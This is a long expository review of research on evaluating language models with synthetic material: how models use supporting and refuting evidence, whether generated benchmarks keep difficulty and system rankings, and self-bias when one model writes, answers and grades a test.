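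The two models tested, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, were fairly small. On the artificial datasets, evidence that supported a claim moved the models strongly, while evidence that refuted one often pushed them the wrong way, an effect called context-repulsion. On DRUID, which uses evidence from the web, supporting evidence had less effect and context-repulsion was rare. The artificial datasets therefore overstated how much the models use supporting passages and often understated how much they use refuting ones. Testing only on ConflictQA might have suggested that models follow supporting evidence and resist refuting evidence, a pattern that was much weaker with web evidence.

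The team also measured how often the evidence contradicted Llama 3.1 8B's closed-book verdict:

- 97.41% of the supporting evidence in CounterFact
- 71.16% of the refuting evidence in ConflictQA
- 58.09% of the supporting evidence in DRUID

The figures come from different kinds of subset, so the three datasets can't be compared directly. CounterFact's claims are false by design, so evidence that supports them will contradict any model that knows the facts. The DRUID figure may also include guesses, because fact-checkers tend to examine doubtful claims and a model could answer "False" without knowing anything about the subject. The figures do support the narrower point that artificial datasets contain far more conflict than a model would usually meet.

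### Whether authorship explains the difference

DRUID differs from the artificial datasets in many ways besides who wrote the evidence. Its claims and passages are longer, it has more hedging, and its passages are less explicit about the people and places in the claim. In several of these respects, ConflictQA's generated passages are closer to DRUID than CounterFact's templates are. The comparison therefore supports using realistic evidence, but it doesn't isolate the effect of having a language model write the evidence.

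Some results suggest that directness matters more than authorship. Both models were more likely to follow refuting evidence when it was human-written text from fact-checking sites. Hagström and colleagues think this may be because fact-checkers use assertive language and discuss the claim directly. A benchmark built from fact-checkers' summaries might therefore be as easy as one built from generated notes.

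Similarity to the claim, however, had little connection with context utilisation on DRUID. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* measured something different, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Similarity may influence which of two passages a model follows when both offer an answer, yet be a poor predictor of how far a single passage shifts the model's answer. In web evidence, where half the passages don't settle the question, a passage can also share many words with a claim without giving any reason to accept or reject it.

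These findings come only from fact-checking, and they show only that features of the text correlate with context utilisation. An experiment could rewrite the same web passages to be more direct and test whether directness causes the difference in context utilisation.

A follow-up, *CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025), found a similar gap between artificial and realistic evidence. It tested 11 models, from GPT-2 XL to GPT-4.1, on CounterFact, Natural Questions and DRUID, using a simpler score than ACU. A model scored 1 if it gave the answer that relevant evidence supported, or kept its closed-book answer when the evidence was irrelevant, and 0 otherwise.

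The study focused on seven techniques for improving how models use evidence, such as better prompts, extra training and changes to how a model selects its next word. Several of these brought every model close to a perfect score on CounterFact passages that contradicted its memory, but none of those brought a comparable improvement on the other two datasets, Natural Questions and DRUID. The highest average score on relevant evidence, whether or not it agreed with the model's memory, was 100% on CounterFact and about 74% on each of the others. A developer who tested only on CounterFact could wrongly conclude that these techniques had solved the problem of getting models to use evidence.

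Larger models generally used evidence better on Natural Questions and DRUID, but did worse on CounterFact. Hagström, Kim and colleagues suggest that a single unsupported sentence is too little to override a large model's stronger prior knowledge. If so, a better model could score worse when the evidence is artificial and very short.

*CUB* doesn't settle how models treat generated passages, because none of its three datasets consists of passages that a language model wrote from scratch. The conflicting passages for Natural Questions are Wikipedia text with the answer replaced. *CUB* also leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, because several of the techniques didn't suit them.

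### Whether newer models have the same preference

None of these later studies repeats the original test, in which a generated passage supporting a wrong answer competes with a correct retrieved one. The strong preference for generated passages has therefore been established only for four models from 2023. The paraphrasing results make a general preference for machine-generated wording unlikely, at least in reader models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They do not show whether a current model would still follow a confident, complete and false passage over a correct but fragmentary one.

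A multilingual study used both Wikipedia-based and model-written evidence, but for different kinds of questions, so it can't isolate the effect of the evidence's source. In *When Abundance Conceals Weakness*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) translated questions from ConflictQA into ten languages and tested six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. For 898 factual questions from PopQA, they used evidence based on Wikipedia, removing or replacing the correct answer when the evidence was meant to mislead. For 1,000 true-or-false questions from StrategyQA, they used evidence written by language models.

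One measure is how often a model kept a correct answer when the evidence contradicted it, and the other is how often it corrected a wrong answer when the evidence was right. Both are averages over all models and languages, with the question and the evidence in the same language.

| | PopQA, evidence based on Wikipedia | StrategyQA, generated evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Kept a correct answer against false evidence | 13.4% | 28.4% |
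| Corrected a wrong answer with true evidence | 81% | 85% |

The models resisted false generated evidence about twice as often as false evidence based on Wikipedia, the opposite of the earlier preference, but this may be partly because the tasks also differed. StrategyQA asks multi-step true-or-false questions, so a model that ignores the evidence and guesses will be right half the time. The difference also varied by model. In English, Qwen3-80B kept 51.4% of its correct StrategyQA answers and 17.8% of its correct PopQA answers, while Aya-Expanse-8B kept slightly fewer on StrategyQA (11.8%) than on PopQA (13.3%). Zhao, Huang and colleagues also switched off step-by-step reasoning in models that had it, so the results may not apply to those models in normal use.

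The study does show that recent models often follow the evidence they are given, whether it's right or wrong. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) reports the same result for a different task, in which models wrote short texts from structured facts about Czech and Slovak subjects, some true and some altered. On a scale from 1 to 5, the texts based on altered facts scored only 0.05 lower for faithfulness to the input. The researchers also found that a badly chosen grader model would have exaggerated this difference, so part of a model's apparent resistance to false evidence can come from the grading.

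A model can follow a document without believing it. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) placed false statements in a model's instructions, including that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, then asked questions that depended on the statement without telling the model to use it. In one test, Qwen3-8B went along with the false statement in 30% of its responses, but did so without naming the prompt as its source in only 8%.

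Researchers also examined the model's internal activity with a method that translates it into the words it most resembles. Words such as "false" and "incorrect" were much more prominent when the prompt contained a false statement than when it contained none. For this measurement, the model processed responses from another version trained to accept such statements. The results were similar when it processed only the prompt. The model thus seems to have recognised many of the statements as false, even though it sometimes used them in its answers.

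Sutradhar and Roger used short statements and did not compare generated passages with retrieved ones. Their result still affects how to interpret a high context-utilisation score, because a model may be reporting what a document says without believing it. In a test of reasoning from evidence, an answer that begins "according to the document" is appropriate. To find out what the model believes, an experimenter has to ask about the same fact again without telling it to rely on the document.

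## Whether synthetic tests keep the difficulty and the ranking of systems

A benchmark built from generated material may inflate systems' scores and still rank the systems correctly. It could then be used to compare systems, but not to measure how good each one is.

Researchers have tested both uses by comparing generated benchmarks with human-made ones. In nearly all of these studies, language models wrote the questions but people wrote the documents. Only *SHELF* uses wholly generated documents, and its tasks don't involve answering questions. Most of the findings therefore apply to generated evidence only by analogy.

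### Valid questions that were easier

In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo recreate parts of two reading benchmarks that paid workers had written. CondaQA tests whether a model understands negation, and DROP tests counting, sorting and arithmetic with facts from a passage. GPT-4-Turbo wrote new questions about Wikipedia passages from the original benchmarks.

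It also made small edits. For DROP, it mainly added a reasoning step to a question. For CondaQA, it changed the passage by rephrasing the negation, removing it or changing what it applied to. In a human-written example of the last kind, the original passage describes a fire that destroys nearly all of a man's possessions except a guitar and a car. In the edited passage, the guitar burns too, which changes the answer to whether he could still play it. The passages were otherwise human-written.

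A question or edit counted as valid if it followed the original instructions to the human writers. Few questions were valid at first. The team then wrote prompts that led the model through the task in steps, had it write eight questions per passage, and kept the first one that passed several automatic checks. One of the researchers judged about 73% of the resulting CondaQA questions and 89% of the DROP questions valid.

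Sixteen language-processing researchers then compared generated and human-written items. They judged 64.5% of the generated CondaQA questions valid, compared with 58.1% of the human-written ones. For DROP, the figures were 81.2% and 78.1%. They also preferred the generated version more often than the human-written one in every category except DROP's added reasoning steps.

Finally, five models were tested on both versions. The generated version included only items that one researcher had found valid and that at least two of three hired annotators had answered the same way. The table shows accuracy for CondaQA and, for DROP, F1, which gives partial credit for an answer that shares words with the reference.

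| Reader model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

Every model scored higher on the generated version, by 17 to 24 points on DROP and by 0.4 to 14 points on CondaQA. Gill and colleagues think the generated items were easier because they were simpler and kept closely to the guidelines. Human writers interpreted the guidelines more loosely and added their own flourishes. Reviewers could count these as small flaws, but they made the items harder. The human CondaQA questions were also much longer. The team suspects that its prompts and checks may have raised validity while making the items easier.

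The DROP gap is probably smaller than the table suggests, because the human-written sample was unusually hard. On the larger set of original questions, o3-mini scored 84.3 and Llama 70.9, so the generated questions were only about 7 points easier than that set for o3-mini and about 4 for Llama. DROP's original writers also had to produce questions that an earlier reading model could not answer, which the team did not require of GPT-4-Turbo. The team removed ambiguous items from the generated version but not from the original, so some human questions may have been hard because they were unclear. Ambiguity can't be the main reason, though, since people score 91.9% on CondaQA and 96.4 on DROP.

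The order of the models stayed the same on DROP, but on CondaQA GPT-4o went from last place to first. A stricter measure gives credit for a CondaQA question only if the model answers it correctly for the original passage and all three edited ones. By that measure, Llama fell from first place to last, from 51.2% to 36.4%. The percentages imply only 43 or 44 questions in each version, so chance may explain part of this fall, but the generated CondaQA questions did not help every model equally.

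### What a rank correlation can hide

Researchers usually summarise the agreement between two rankings in a single number. Kendall's τ (tau) compares every pair of systems. If *C* is the number of pairs that both tests put in the same order and *D* the number that they put in opposite orders, then, without ties,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Spearman's ρ (rho) uses the difference *d* between each system's positions in the two rankings. For *n* systems,

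ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Kendall's τ and Spearman's ρ are both 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and around 0 for unrelated ones. For the five models on CondaQA, four pairs kept their order and six reversed it, so τ is −0.2, and ρ is −0.3. Neither measures whether one test is easier than the other, so the scores can be wrong even when both values are high.

A high value can also hide disagreement about the best systems. In this invented example, ten systems take a human-written and a generated test:

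| System | Human-written test | Generated test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 91 |
| B | 80 | 93 |
| C | 78 | 95 |
| D to J | 65 down to 23 | 80 down to 38, in the same order |

The two tests rank the top three systems, A, B and C, in opposite orders, so Kendall's τ and Spearman's ρ are both −1 for those three. Across all ten systems, only 3 of the 45 pairs are reversed, so τ is 0.87 and ρ is 0.95. Adding more weak systems would raise both coefficients, because almost any test will rank a very weak system below a strong one.

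Someone choosing a system can instead measure how many points they would lose by relying on the generated test. This loss is the difference in score on the human-written test between that test's winner and the generated test's winner. Here, choosing C instead of A loses 4 points. On CondaQA, the generated questions would lead to choosing GPT-4o instead of Llama, a loss of 11 points. On DROP, o3-mini wins on both versions, so the loss is zero.

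*SynDL* (2024), a synthetic collection for testing search systems, reports a Kendall's τ of 0.86 between its ranking of 37 systems and the ranking from human judgments. The 37 systems form 666 pairs, so the rankings disagree on roughly 48 of them. The coefficient doesn't show whether those pairs are near the top, and the paper sensibly compares the top-ranked systems separately.

### Ranking RAG systems

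van Elburg and colleagues used Kendall's τ in their study of machine-written questions and answers about real documents. Two of their four datasets were public: SQuAD and ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions with long answers. The other two, Launchpad and Sales, came from the software company Pega and contained questions that people had really asked its internal assistants. GPT-4o wrote 100 new questions with answers for each dataset, and the human-made tests had 94 to 100 questions each.

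In one experiment, the researchers kept the language model fixed and varied the search settings. The four systems supplied the model with one passage, up to five, up to ten, or always ten however poor the match. The synthetic and human-made tests ranked the systems in mostly the same order. Averaged over the datasets, τ was 0.84 when answers were scored with BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences, and 0.67 with two other measures of similarity to the reference answer. Four systems form six pairs, so a τ of 0.67 corresponds to one pair ranked in the opposite order.

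That agreement was fairly easy to achieve, because systems that received more passages usually did better on both kinds of test. There was almost no agreement (τ = 0.08) on a measure of whether the search put the most relevant passages first. One passage was usually enough for the synthetic questions, but the system with a single passage did clearly worse on most of the human ones.

In another experiment, the search settings stayed fixed and the language model varied among GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and a 7-billion-parameter Llama. The rankings often disagreed, and some values of τ were negative. Van Elburg and colleagues suggest that style varies more between models than between search settings, so models' scores depend more on how a question is phrased. GPT-4o may also have had an advantage because it wrote the questions.

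Noise may also explain some of the disagreement. An accuracy of 80% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 4 points, so even two human-made tests of this size could rank similar models differently. The researchers did not test for statistical significance because they had few systems. Their human benchmark was also not written entirely by people, because an assistant generated the answers for the two company datasets and an expert then edited them. This may have favoured models that write like that assistant.

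The result for search settings doesn't hold for every choice of search method. Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, tested an information system for students at a Warsaw university. They used a Google tool to generate 1,851 questions from the university's pages and collected 322 real questions from students, 165 of which could be matched to a page. The table shows how often the right page was among the first five results. The first two systems compare vectors, and the hybrid also matches words with BM25.

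| Search system | Generated questions | Students' questions | Seconds per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChromaDB, vectors only | 82.0% | 52.7% | 0.33 |
| Qdrant, vectors only | 84.9% | 54.5% | 1.57 |
| Qdrant, hybrid | 89.6% | 52.7% | 2.70 |

The generated questions favour the hybrid system, which is eight times slower than the fastest one and no more accurate on students' questions. Its word matching helped with generated questions, which averaged 15.7 words and contained many keywords. Students' questions averaged 6.8 words and were sometimes just "Timetable?".

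The students' questions don't produce a useful ranking either. The best and worst of the three systems differ by about three questions. A quarter of the questions that could be matched to a page concerned the academic calendar, and always returning the five most requested pages would have found the right one 54.5% of the time, as often as the best system. Kucia and Gawlik therefore recommend using both generated questions, to test whether a system can find pages across the whole collection, and real ones, to test whether it can handle what people ask.

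Research on search engines also found generated questions easier. In *Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation* (2024), every type of system scored higher on generated queries than on real ones. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) examined 82 queries, 31 of them generated, and allowed for features such as query length and difficulty. When people judged the results, systems scored about 0.06 higher on queries written by GPT-4, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings agreed better than scores, with moderate to high values of τ.

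### Questions generated from existing documents

In *YourBench*, Shashidhar, Fourier and colleagues (2025) report a perfect rank correlation between models' scores on an original test and a synthetic version. They recreated seven subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. For each subject, language models read a few Wikipedia pages and wrote new questions in MMLU's style, for less than two dollars. Eight models then took both tests. The table gives each model's average score across the seven subjects.

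| Reader model | Original MMLU | Generated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 84.8% | 73.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 83.4% | 69.9% |
| Qwen1 72B | 80.3% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.6% | 69.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0% | 66.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 72.4% | 66.2% |
| Qwen1 7B | 62.0% | 59.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.0% | 42.8% |

The order is identical, so ρ is 1. But the models range from a weak 7-billion-parameter system from 2023 to one ten times larger from 2024, and even a poor test could separate those. The second, third and fourth models are nearly 6 points apart on MMLU but only about half a point apart on the generated questions. The published standard errors imply an uncertainty of about 0.9 points in each of those averages. The fifth and sixth models are also less than half a point apart.

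If the models within each of these two groups were really tied on the generated test, chance alone would put them all in MMLU's order one time in twelve. The averages printed in the paper don't match its subject scores and would give a ρ of 0.93. The result is good evidence that generated questions can separate strong models from weak ones, but poor evidence that they can separate models of similar strength.

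Shashidhar and colleagues also calculated the correlation over all 56 combinations of model and subject, and ρ was only 0.30. The main reason seems to be that some subjects became harder and others easier. Qwen2.5 72B's score fell from 91% to 52% in social science but rose from 56% to 65% in virology. A model's score on the generated questions for one subject is therefore a poor guide to its MMLU score for that subject, even though the models' overall order held.

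Some of the added difficulty may also come from faulty questions, which a model can get wrong without lacking any knowledge. In a separate check, people reviewed 2,000 questions that the same software had generated from other documents and judged about 85% of them valid.

Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, compared generated and human questions on six datasets, including SQuAD and TriviaQA. They split each document into sections and had a model list the topics in each section and write one question per topic. When a group of five models wrote the questions, average scores on the generated and human multiple-choice questions correlated at ρ = 0.97.

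They also found a Pearson correlation of 0.75 across combinations of model and dataset. This correlation is high when scores on one test rise in a straight line with scores on the other. Like a rank correlation, it ignores a constant difference in difficulty, so even a perfect value would not mean the scores were equal.

The ranking depended heavily on which model wrote the questions:

| Writer model | ρ, multiple choice | ρ, open-ended |
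|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| Phi-4 | 0.70 | 0.18 |

GPT-4.1 mini wrote multiple-choice questions that nearly every reader answered correctly, so the readers' scores could differ only slightly. Majurski and Matuszek suspect that some writer models put so much detail into a question that it hints at the answer. One successful study therefore doesn't validate the method for another writer model, or even for the same model with another question format.

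Llama 4 Maverick had also rewritten the human-written questions in five of the six datasets so that they could stand alone, adding wrong answer options where needed. Many of the originals made no sense without their passage, such as one asking on what day "the game" was played. Llama 4 Maverick's own questions agreed best with the human ones, and its rewriting may have contributed to that.

In both studies, the question writer worked from the documents, but the models answered without seeing the documents. The results therefore concern what models know, not how well they use evidence. A benchmark builder who already has questions and needs documents has the reverse task.

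### Documents that models wrote

*SHELF* tests the opposite case, but with library tasks instead of questions. Its main test of difficulty is assigning each document to one of 21 subjects. A simple classifier based on word counts scored 0.88 out of 1 on the generated documents, 0.51 on passages from Project Gutenberg books, and 0.56 on library catalogue records. The gap remained when all the documents were cut to 200 words, so length wasn't the reason for it.

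Within the first 200 words, 19% of the generated documents contain the exact name of their subject class, compared with 6% of the Gutenberg passages. The writer models had received a description of the subject and the exact names of the topics to cover, so this resembles the problem of an evidence document that states its answer. Deleting label words lowered the average score by 3.4 points on the generated documents and by 1.2 points on the Gutenberg passages. The repeated labels therefore explain only a small part of the gap.

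Deleting those words hardly changed the ranking of the models (ρ = 0.99). This is the favourable case for generated documents, in which an unrealistic feature raises scores but gives no system much of an advantage.

Rankings of 24 models on the generated documents also agreed fairly well with rankings on human text. For subject classification, ρ was 0.87 with Gutenberg and 0.77 with the catalogue records. The two human-made collections agreed with each other at 0.96, which suggests that closer agreement was possible, although with only 24 models the difference could be due to chance.

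*SHELF* also shows the effect from the invented example in a real case. When its author removed the three weakest models, agreement with the catalogue records fell from 0.77 to 0.66, with a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.93. The generated documents could therefore be a good or a poor guide to the order of the models that a library might consider using.

The models in that comparison turn texts into vectors and don't write answers. The closest evidence on question answering comes from an experiment by Ross and colleagues. Four readers answered the same questions from Wikipedia pages and from paraphrases of them. Llama's paraphrases left the ranking of the readers unchanged. With Gemma's paraphrases, the second and third readers swapped places, but they had been only 0.6 points apart on the original pages. Rewriting real pages therefore barely changed the ranking, though this is a weak test because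 it included only four readers.

None of these studies tests many readers on the same questions twice, once with human-written documents and once with documents a model wrote from scratch. A benchmark builder can run a small version of that test on questions that already have human evidence. To show whether generated documents can guide a choice between systems, the test should include several readers of similar strength and enough questions to tell them apart.

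## When one model writes, answers and grades

A comparison of several reader models can mislead if one of them also wrote the documents or grades the answers. Using one model as writer, reader and grader is cheap, but that model may score better than it should. Researchers call this advantage self-bias, and the term also covers cases where the models are closely related, such as two from the same company.

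Studies differ on how large self-bias is. Most of them examine generated questions, texts for translation, or grading, so their results may not apply to evidence documents.

### Writing a test and grading it

Xu and colleagues separated the effects of writing and grading in translation tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each of four languages with relatively little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara. All three then translated every text into English. For each text, the researchers ranked the three translations by score, with 1 as the best rank. They defined self-bias as

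self-bias = a model's average rank on its own test − its average rank on the other models' tests

A negative number means the model ranks better on its own test than on the others. The table gives average ranks when each model both wrote the texts and graded the translations. These averages are all below 2, apparently because tied translations shared the better rank.

| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT's test | Claude's test |
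|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Claude's self-bias is 1.12 minus the average of 1.56 and 1.78, or −0.55. Every model came first on its own test, so someone who chose a translator by Claude's test would pick Claude, which came last on the other two.

A model's score on this measure also depends on the other models' biases. If Gemini and GPT each favour themselves, Claude will do worse on their tests and appear biased even if its own test is fair. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they measure relative preference, not distance from the truth.

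The researchers isolated the effect of writing by replacing the grader with MetricX-QE, an automatic translation metric unrelated to the three models. They isolated the effect of grading by having the models grade translations of human-written texts.

| Role of the model | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes only | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Grades only | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
| Writes and grades | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

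Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound, because all three models had a larger self-bias when they both wrote and graded than when they only wrote. This shows that grading adds to the effect of writing. It doesn't show that writing adds to the effect of grading, since Gemini and GPT had a larger self-bias when they only graded than when they did both. Only Claude's self-bias was largest when it did both. The grading-only test also used different texts, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the others.

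### What more varied texts repaired

Writing the texts seems to help a model, partly because the model avoids material it can't handle. When Gemini had to write a reference translation along with each Bemba text, translations of the texts had an average error score of 2.73, compared with 8.49 when it wrote only the text. But self-bias persisted even when the models wrote no reference translations.

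The other is that each model handles the quirks of its own writing better than its competitors do. In Aymara and Bemba, 22% of Gemini's texts got stuck repeating the same words, compared with 6% of GPT's and none of Claude's. One text about mobile phones repeated a single word dozens of times, and Gemini's translation left the repetition out. But the advantage was modest, since Gemini kept the repetition in 90% of its translations of its own faulty Aymara texts, and the other two models kept it in 94% of theirs.

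Xu and colleagues tested whether more variety would help by selecting the 50 texts from each model's 200 that were least similar to the rest. The table compares the results with those for 50 texts chosen at random, averaged over Aymara and Bemba.

| | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes only, random texts | −0.21 | −0.24 | −0.05 |
| Writes only, most varied texts | −0.17 | −0.20 | +0.05 |
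| Writes and grades, random texts | −0.34 | −0.26 | −0.62 |
| Writes and grades, most varied texts | −0.25 | −0.27 | −0.60 |

Variety reduced the bias from writing a little for every model. Once the models also graded, it made a noticeable difference only for Gemini.

The language of the texts had a much larger effect. When the models wrote in English for translation into Bemba or Aymara, self-bias never exceeded 0.15 in either direction. On open-ended chat questions in English, self-bias was close to zero for Gemini and Claude but still −0.21 for GPT. Most evidence documents are in English, so the figures for Bemba and Aymara probably overstate the problem for these documents.

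Self-bias also matters less when the model that does the writing isn't among those being evaluated. The same three models gave largely the same ranking of three weaker open models, whose differences in quality outweighed most of the bias.

### How much comes from wrong reference answers

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, studied tests made of questions and answers, and used a human-written test as the baseline. Because tests differ in difficulty, they first divided a model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models on the same test:

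relative score = model's accuracy / average accuracy of the reference models

self-bias = relative score on the model's own test − relative score on the human-written test

Here a positive self-bias means that the model has an advantage on its own test. In an invented example, a model scores 84% on its own test, where the reference models average 70%, and 66% on a human-written test, where they average 60%. Dividing its scores by those averages gives relative scores of 1.20 and 1.10, and its self-bias is the difference, 0.10.

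Across seven models, the average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the reference models average 60%, these values equal advantages of about 6 and 3.5 percentage points. Yuan and colleagues then tested three possible causes of the bias separately.

| Cause | How they isolated it | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | The model rephrased human-written questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |
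| Choice of questions | The model wrote the questions, and o3-mini reworded and answered them in place of a person | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wrong reference answers | The model supplied the reference answers to human-written questions | 0.092 | 0.055 |

The three effects overlap, since their sum is more than the total self-bias. Wrong reference answers account for 67% of that sum in mathematics and 80% in language understanding.

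A short proof in the paper explains why a model benefits from its own reference answers. Let pᵢ(y) be the probability that model *i* gives answer *y* to a question. If the model answers the question twice, once to create the reference and once as a test, the two answers match with probability Σ pᵢ(y)². For *T* models, the average of this probability exceeds the average over all pairings of a reference writer and a reader by

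(1 / 2T²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ Σ_y (pᵢ(y) − pⱼ(y))²

Squares can't be negative, so models' average score is never lower when they use their own references. Any advantage comes entirely from consistency, because the true answer doesn't appear in the formula. Suppose one model always names Martin Ransohoff as the producer of *The Cardinal* and another always names Otto Preminger. Each scores 100% against its own reference, but the average over all four pairings is 50%.

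The measurements depend on the human-written tests being a fair baseline. A statistical check suggested that two of the seven models had seen the mathematics test in training and four had seen the language test. Having seen a test would raise those models' scores on it, making their self-bias look too small and the other models' self-bias look too large.

Yuan and colleagues try to reduce self-bias by having several models build the test together. The models combine their lists of topics, reword one another's questions, and revise their reference answers after seeing the others' answers. The researchers then merge the tests, giving more weight to those whose results agree with the merged test. The table shows the self-bias that remains after each stage.

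| | Mathematics | Language understanding | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model writes the test | 0.121 | 0.080 | 0.110 |
| Shared topics, rewording and revised answers | 0.100 | 0.052 | 0.093 |
| Tests merged equally | 0.022 | 0.008 | 0.018 |
| Tests merged by weight | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

Most of the improvement came from merging, which reduces each model's advantage because each model wrote only part of the test. Across all settings, the average correlation with scores on human-written tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833.

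Merging does little to correct mistakes that the writers share. When o3-mini graded the reference answers in mathematics, it marked 87.7% correct before merging and 89.2% after. A test can therefore show little bias toward any of its writers and still have wrong reference answers for about one question in nine.

### Using the grader to improve the answers

A system can also gain an unfair advantage by using its grader to produce its results. Dietz and colleagues, for example, re-sorted each search system's passages by Umbrela's grades, using the original order only to break ties, and then scored the systems with Umbrela too. The scoring therefore mostly checked that the sorting had worked, which explains why some systems got nearly perfect scores from Umbrela but not from human judges.

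The rankings were least reliable among the top systems, which a buyer or researcher would most want to tell apart. Kendall's τ between Umbrela's ranking and the human one was 0.63 across all 60 re-sorted systems but only 0.44 among the top 20, which means the two rankings disagreed on the order of about 28% of pairs of those systems.

Re-sorting did improve the results as judged by humans, so developers have good reason to use such a tool. But measuring the improvement with the same tool is a mistake. A question-answering system would have the same problem if it drafted several answers and submitted the one its grader scored highest.

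### A swap of the writer model

Wu, Furnas and colleagues (2025), in *Sci2Pol*, found no special advantage for models from the same family as the one that wrote the test material. Their benchmark tests whether models can turn scientific papers into briefs for policymakers. OpenAI's o3 wrote some of the test material, and GPT-4o, also from OpenAI, was one of the models tested. To check for circularity, the team had DeepSeek-R1 write a second version of one task, in which a model decides whether a paper supports or contradicts a claim.

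| Reader model | Claims by o3 | Claims by DeepSeek-R1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.6 | 86.9 | −11.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 99.0 | 89.0 | −10.0 |

If models did better on claims written by a model from their own family, GPT-4o should have lost more than DeepSeek-V3 when the writer changed. It lost 1.7 points more, but the published uncertainties imply a standard deviation of about 1.7 points for that difference, so it could easily be chance. The result is evidence against a large family advantage but is compatible with an advantage of several points. Both models also scored close to 100% on o3's claims, which left little room for an advantage to show.

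Wu and colleagues attribute the general fall in scores to harder claims from DeepSeek-R1, although wrong labels would have the same effect.

In a second check, MiniMax-M2 replaced o3 as the writer of reference texts for two writing tasks, and no score changed by as much as one point. However, o3 had written these texts for only 20 of the 85 papers, because the others already had suitable human-written sections.

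Changing the grader had a much larger effect. DeepSeek-V3 led GPT-4o by 17 points on descriptions of a study's methods when Gemini 2.5 Pro graded, and by 3 points when MiniMax-M2 did. Neither grader comes from the same company as DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-4o, so the choice of grader can change the gap between two models even without self-bias.

### Planted errors

Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, tested whether graders overlook errors in their own answers. They took questions and source passages from an existing benchmark and had language models alter one fact in the passages. For example, a 48% rise in attendance at women's professional basketball games became a 35% rise. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered from the altered passages, often repeating the false fact. The same three models then graded every answer against the original passages, without knowing what had changed.

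The table shows how often, in percent, each grader flagged answers containing the planted error, for the 275 questions that passed all the researchers' checks.

| Grader | GPT's answers | Grok's answers | Gemini's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 78.1 | 81.6 | 83.2 |
| Grok | 77.8 | 79.6 | 85.8 |
| Gemini | 86.4 | 85.0 | 90.6 |

Selvam and Ghosh compared each model's grading of its own answers with the other two graders' average on the same answers. This is fairer than comparing how a model grades its own answers with how it grades other models' answers, because the other models' answers may contain more obvious errors. On average, models caught planted errors in their own answers 0.5 percentage points less often than the other graders did (95% interval −2.7 to +1.7). The study therefore found no robust sign that models were lenient towards planted errors in their own answers.

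The separate figures were −3.8 points for GPT, −3.7 for Grok and +6.0 for Gemini. The table suggests that they differ because Gemini was the strictest grader of all the answers, including its own. This is a simpler explanation than opposite biases cancelling out. The overall average largely removes differences in strictness, because each model appears equally often as the matching grader and as one of the others.

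Among answers that had avoided the planted error, models flagged their own answers 4.3 points less often than the other graders did (interval −6.6 to −2.0). Selvam and Ghosh don't regard this as leniency, because graders could flag any error and these answers might contain errors other than the planted one. In a human review of 25 such flags, 22 pointed to a real error of another kind and none was a clear false alarm.

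But if most of these flags were correct, a model that raised fewer of them on its own answers probably missed more real errors. Models would then be somewhat worse at catching unplanned errors in their own answers, though no worse at catching planted ones. This is only a possibility, because the review was small and had only one reviewer.

### Whether reference errors affect all models equally

The *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* has 57,750 machine-written questions and answers. To guard against circularity, it uses models from different companies, averages the marks of several graders, and checks whether the strongest models agree with the reference answers. The paper also argues that any remaining errors in those answers affect all models equally.

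Testing models from several companies makes it easier to notice the peculiarities of one company's models, but the study of shared errors by Kim and colleagues showed that mistakes aren't independent across companies. Averaging several graders reduces the effect of any one grader's preferences, but a wrong reference answer can mislead all of them.

The benchmark's makers used the agreement among the strongest models to estimate that the risk of invented content is at most 1.7%. They assumed that whenever a reference is wrong, at least one strong model will disagree with it. If all the strong models repeated the error half the time, the limit would double to 3.4%.

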